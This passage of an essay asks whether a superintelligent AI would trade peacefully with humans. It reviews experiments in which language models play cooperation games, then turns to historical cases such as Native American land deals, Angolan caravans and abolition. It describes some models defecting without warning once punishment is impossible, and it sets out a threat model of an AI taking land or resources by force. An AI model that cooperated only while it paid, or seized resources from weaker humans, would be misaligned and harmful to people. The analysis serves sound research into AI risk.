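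There is some evidence that capability helps within a family. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated 39% to 40% of the time and its four larger models 69% to 71.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated at 48.4%, far above the small GPT-5 models. At Google, however, Gemini 3 Pro (56.2%) did no better than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (56.8%). And from one generation to the next, models of similar size moved in opposite directions:

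| Model line | Oldest tested | Next | Newest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano, 15.1% | – | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

Both companies' models became more capable over this period, so greater capability can't explain both trends. A cooperative model also may not be easy to bargain with. Affonso found that models that cooperated about 70% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand a smaller share when they bargained over a sum.

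Nobody can punish a defection in the last round of a ten-round game, so that round comes close to testing the reply to the argument for cooperation. In human experiments, 10% to 20% of players typically still cooperate then. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and about 57% of the time in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87% and stayed above 54% through the ninth round, then dropped to 0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to 0% in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

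The two Gemini models behaved as instrumental cooperators should, keeping up a good reputation only while it was useful. Future payoffs can't explain why the Claude models went on cooperating. Affonso suggests that they may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and their written reasoning did mention fairness and mutual benefit. But he can't rule out that they failed to take into account that cooperating in the last round earns no future payoffs. In that case, they might stop cooperating once they reason more carefully.

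### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had them play a public goods game with seven players and 15 rounds. Each player got 20 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6. With all seven players in one pool, contributors got back less than a quarter of each token they put in. Players could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another at their own expense.

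Llama-3.3-70B, a model without this kind of reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4, and 69% of the time it was a free rider, meaning it gave 5 tokens or fewer. The related o1-preview contributed 9.2.

The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* is too strong for one of the results, though. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of a single model, o3-mini, from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 12.6. Its earnings still fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if everyone had contributed nothing and punished nobody. At high effort the agents also leaned more towards punishment, which costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

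Later reasoning models look more competent. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and three reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. As a check, they also used a "harmony game", in which cooperation is the best choice whatever the other player does. The reasoning models almost always cooperated in this game. The older ones cooperated less consistently, so some of their defections in other games may have been mistakes.

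This supports the idea that better reasoners are better at recognising when cooperation benefits them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reasoning models relied mainly on their partner's past play and reputation. But at the end of the game, when defection was safe, de Melo and colleagues saw the same split as Affonso, with some reasoning models still cooperating and others defecting systematically.

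More memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. After each round there was a 99% chance of another, and the researchers told the models to aim for long-term reward. Cooperation fell as the models saw more past rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or higher in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 21% when it saw the last 80.

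Liu and colleagues think a stray defection sets off retaliation, which continues because the defection stays in the history the models are shown. Cooperation recovered substantially when they replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation. It also often held up better when the models answered without reasoning first. Retraining one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a single game raised its cooperation rate in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points, when its memory covered 80 rounds.

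These agents often failed to cooperate, even though another round was nearly certain and gave them a strong incentive to do so. This fits Trivedi and colleagues' worry about agents that can't reach a better equilibrium together. But the models were small, and the retraining shows that the failure can be fixed. An old grudge would probably not stop a superintelligent AI from cooperating, unless the AI had some other reason to keep the grudge.

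Every model in these experiments, including the most recent (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), has a newer successor. Cooperation rates changed so much in two or three generations that the figures are weak evidence of what a current model would do. The fall and rise in the table would also be hard to extrapolate.

The games are also artificial. The models played for points they couldn't spend. Textbooks have discussed the prisoner's dilemma for decades, so a model may be repeating a familiar answer. Affonso replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with arbitrary letters, but kept the well-known payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Gemini 3 Pro gave its partners no warning in the first nine rounds that it would defect in the tenth, but a model that defects in the last round gains only 2 extra points and can't otherwise harm its partner. An AI with decisive superiority could take everything,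 and it wouldn't need to wait for the last round.

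## What history shows about trade and violence between unequal parties

The players in these experiments risked a few dollars or some points. In some historical cases, one side could take the other's land or freedom and had decades to find out whether trade was more profitable.

### Did better reasoning make people less violent?

Scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. The largest gains came on abstract tasks, such as saying what a dog and a rabbit have in common. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker proposes a "moral Flynn effect". He thinks the same habit of abstract thinking strengthened both the moral and the game-theoretic ways that reason leads to peace.

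Nobody can run that experiment on whole societies, so Pinker collects correlations. People with higher scores commit fewer violent crimes, even compared with others of the same social class. British children who scored well at ten held less racist views at thirty. Countries that sent more children to school had fewer civil wars. Pinker also cites Jones's comparison of American colleges.

Schooling tends to come with wealth and stable government, so these correlations can't show how much reasoning contributed. Pinker estimates that the English were about fifty times less likely to be murdered in the twentieth century than in the Middle Ages, but most of that decline came before the measured rise in test scores. Both world wars happened while scores were rising. Pinker also lists the state and commerce as separate causes of peace. A state punishes attackers and commerce makes neighbours worth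 more alive, so both can reduce violence without anyone reasoning better.

Other critics doubt that reason did much to reduce violence, or that violence has fallen as much as claimed. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people mostly reach moral judgements by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. If so, cleverer people may just find better excuses. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb contend that the decades since 1945 are too few to show that very large wars have become less likely.

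Even if Pinker is right about the cause, most of his evidence concerns people who could hit back. In feuds, civil wars and wars between great powers, each side can hurt the other, and a murderer has to fear the victim's relatives or the police. Pinker also covers slaves, children and animals, but there he relies mainly on sympathy and on the moral route from reason to peace, which the game-theoretic argument doesn't use.

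### Buying and taking land in North America

The European conquest of the Americas is a better test, because power shifted while the two sides were dealing with each other. Yudkowsky remarks that comparative advantage did not guarantee that Europeans would gain the most by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. A common reply is that peaceful trade was extensive. Colonists bought furs and deerskins in large quantities, Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum (Native shell beads) as legal tender, and governments bought large tracts of land.

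Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why white settlers bought Native American land at some times and fought for it at others. According to the summary in The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, their model explains the choice by the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Better weapons lower the cost of fighting, and unclear ownership raises the cost of negotiating. Land rights were less clear among the nations that followed the bison herds than among the farming nations of the East.

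In Anderson and McChesney's counts, reported in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties with Native Americans far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades and became much more frequent after the Civil War. Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this change to the standing army. Before that, settlers who wanted land had to fight for it themselves or call on a local militia. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* describes their argument that the army let settlers and railroads pass the cost of fighting to taxpayers and created professional soldiers who gained from war even when the country as a whole lost.

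The army can't be the whole explanation. *Reason* dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s and *The American Conservative* dates it to the years after the Civil War. The later date would be too late to explain why battles had already overtaken treaties. Congress also stopped making treaties in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented having no say in them, so the lack of treaties after that date is weak evidence about military costs. *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier* (Allen, Anderson and Diao, 2026) uses data on more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. It finds that small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government caused most of the conflict, and that the killing stopped when state institutions arrived. Perhaps attackers lost little by using violence, in large campaigns because of the army and in local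 killings because of the absence of law.

Counting treaties as peaceful trade also makes the early period look better than it was. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) used software to place about 600 agreements on a scale from mild to harsh, based on their wording. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, when treaties still far outnumbered battles. Giving the House a part in these deals in 1871 made little difference. He concludes that institutions do little for the weaker party against overwhelming power.

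A stronger party can use force to lower a price without fighting a battle. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model settlers who choose a level of violence before they make an offer for the land. This violence, which includes threats, driving away game and spreading disease, makes it harder for the owners to refuse, so the settlers can offer less. When outside supporters make it easier for the owners to resist, the settlers use less violence and pay more. This result is theoretical, but Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested a similar idea on actual treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for land.

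According to Carlos, Feir and Redish in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, the federal government had decided by 1790 that buying Native land was cheaper than seizing it. The government had little money and no standing army, and it feared that Native nations would side with a European power. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war over a few intruders' settlements would cost other taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements were worth. This cooperation was instrumental, and it lasted about as long as the conditions that made it worthwhile.

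The Cherokee's history is especially strong evidence against the idea that being productive keeps a weaker party safe. They farmed, grew a surplus and took their case to the Supreme Court. The army still marched them to Oklahoma in the 1830s, after settlers had found gold on part of their land. In California, more than 100 nations signed treaties in 1851 that gave up about 66 million acres and kept 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations also lost the land they had meant to keep, without compensation. In Michigan, by contrast, only 651 of roughly 8,000 Native people moved west when officials pressed them to go. Carlos and her co-authors think this was probably because fewer settlers wanted the land.

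The reply to Yudkowsky is right that trade was extensive, but that doesn't refute him. Fur traders needed Native hunters, whereas farmers could use the land without its owners. Even when conquerors needed people alive to work for them, they often used force instead of trading for their labor. In colonial Peru, the Spanish made villages send about a seventh of their adult men at a time to work in the silver and mercury mines.

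### How weaker villages traded with raiders

A better case for cooperation comes from west central Africa. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, studied caravans that travelled inland from the Angolan coast in the late nineteenth century for ivory, rubber and beeswax. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. Caravans controlled the supply of guns, most villages had no defences, and villagers could rarely pursue a caravan that robbed them. Refusing to deal with the robbers afterwards didn't protect a village either, because they could return and rob it again. Yet by the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were supplying exports worth nearly $4 million a year through Angola.

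Thompson took the idea of holding back production until the stronger side pays in advance from Leeson's study. In Leeson's account, the caravan handed over cloth, gin or tobacco on credit, and the villagers collected ivory and rubber only afterward, so there was little to steal in the meantime. The villagers repaid because a caravan that found no goods waiting would take what little they had. A caravan owed ivory also had a reason to protect its debtors from other raiders.

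The method worked badly for villages whose wealth consisted of slaves and livestock, which nobody could leave in the forest until a buyer came. Suppose a caravan can gain 4 immediately by robbing such a village, or 5 later by trading with it on credit. Only patient caravans, those with a discount factor above 0.8, will prefer to trade. Villages charged these caravans a tribute, which helped cover the villages' losses to impatient ones.

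Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers, who may have missed villages that raiders had already destroyed. But the timing fits his explanation. The travellers seldom mentioned credit in the first half of the century, when slaves mattered most to the caravans, and often mentioned it later, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important.

The villagers had a form of protection that Hume did not allow for. They could not punish a caravan, but they could decide how much there was to steal. This worked because the caravans wanted things that only the villagers would collect. It did not protect the villagers when the caravans wanted to take them as slaves. An AI that wanted land, energy or raw materials would be more like the slave raiders than the ivory traders.

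The number of buyers also matters. Leeson notes that a caravan with no competitors could pay villagers so little that they were barely better off than without trade. This is worse for the weaker side than Thompson's version, in which it gets the full benefit of trade.

### Why weak groups sometimes win protection

Groups with little power have sometimes won a great deal, most importantly the abolition of slavery. If slavery ended because it stopped paying, that would support the game-theoretic claim. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the decline of the Caribbean plantations made Britain willing to give up first the slave trade and then slavery. Seymour Drescher later countered that the plantations were still thriving when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost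 it nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years, which is hard to see as a good bargain for Britain.

Moral argument and sympathy explain more of abolition. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against slavery, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano published accounts of what they had been through. Enslaved people also fought. They overthrew their masters in Haiti, and a revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833. In the American Civil War, about 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army. Resistance does give oppressors a self-interested reason to stop, but only when the oppressed group can do them damage.

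Animals are a closer match for Hume's weaker creatures, since they can't organise a revolt or publish accounts of how they are treated. Britain outlawed cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned the most cramped cages for laying hens from 2012. Campaigners won these laws because they cared about the animals, and the cage ban raised farmers' costs. Yet people still kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Sympathy can protect creatures with no power, but even modest economic interests often outweigh it.

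### Ants, dogs and honeyguides

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace replies that humans would gain from trading with ants, but can't because the two can't communicate. Ants could clean the inside of pipes, chase pests off crops or leave a house when asked. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5, much less than a human cleaner costs. An AI could talk to humans, so the comparison with ants would fail.

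One objection is that language alone would not be enough for humans to trade with ants. An ant colony would also have to understand the job and do what it had agreed to, and humans might be just as unable to do what a superintelligence wanted. Yudkowsky's point that a trading partner has to be better than the alternatives also applies. Grace partly concedes this, since ants can do things that humans can't, but she accepts that AI may eventually do everything humans do.

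Dogs and horses are a harder case for Grace's argument, because people communicate with them fairly well. People mostly own these animals, train them and breed them to be more useful. Many dogs live comfortably, but they don't negotiate, and breeders have changed what dogs want. Beekeepers take honey and often leave cheap syrup in its place. Better communication can make a weaker creature easier to use without giving it any power to bargain.

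Unequal species sometimes cooperate in ways that benefit both, or avoid or ignore each other. In parts of Africa, wild birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. The people take the honey and the birds eat the wax. In an experiment in Mozambique, making the traditional call to the birds more than tripled the chance of finding a nest with their help. Nobody owns these birds, so this is close to the trade that Grace has in mind. But the partnership has faded in places where people keep hives or buy sugar.

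Examples of cooperation between species may give too rosy a picture, because species that fared badly are no longer here to count. Most of these mutually beneficial relationships evolved over many generations as both species adapted, and a sudden shift in power would leave no time for that. A stronger party can also do harm through indifference. Humans and their livestock now make up about 96% of the world's mammals by weight. Hunting is part of the reason, but people also cleared forests and grasslands for farming, usually without hostility to the animals that lived there.
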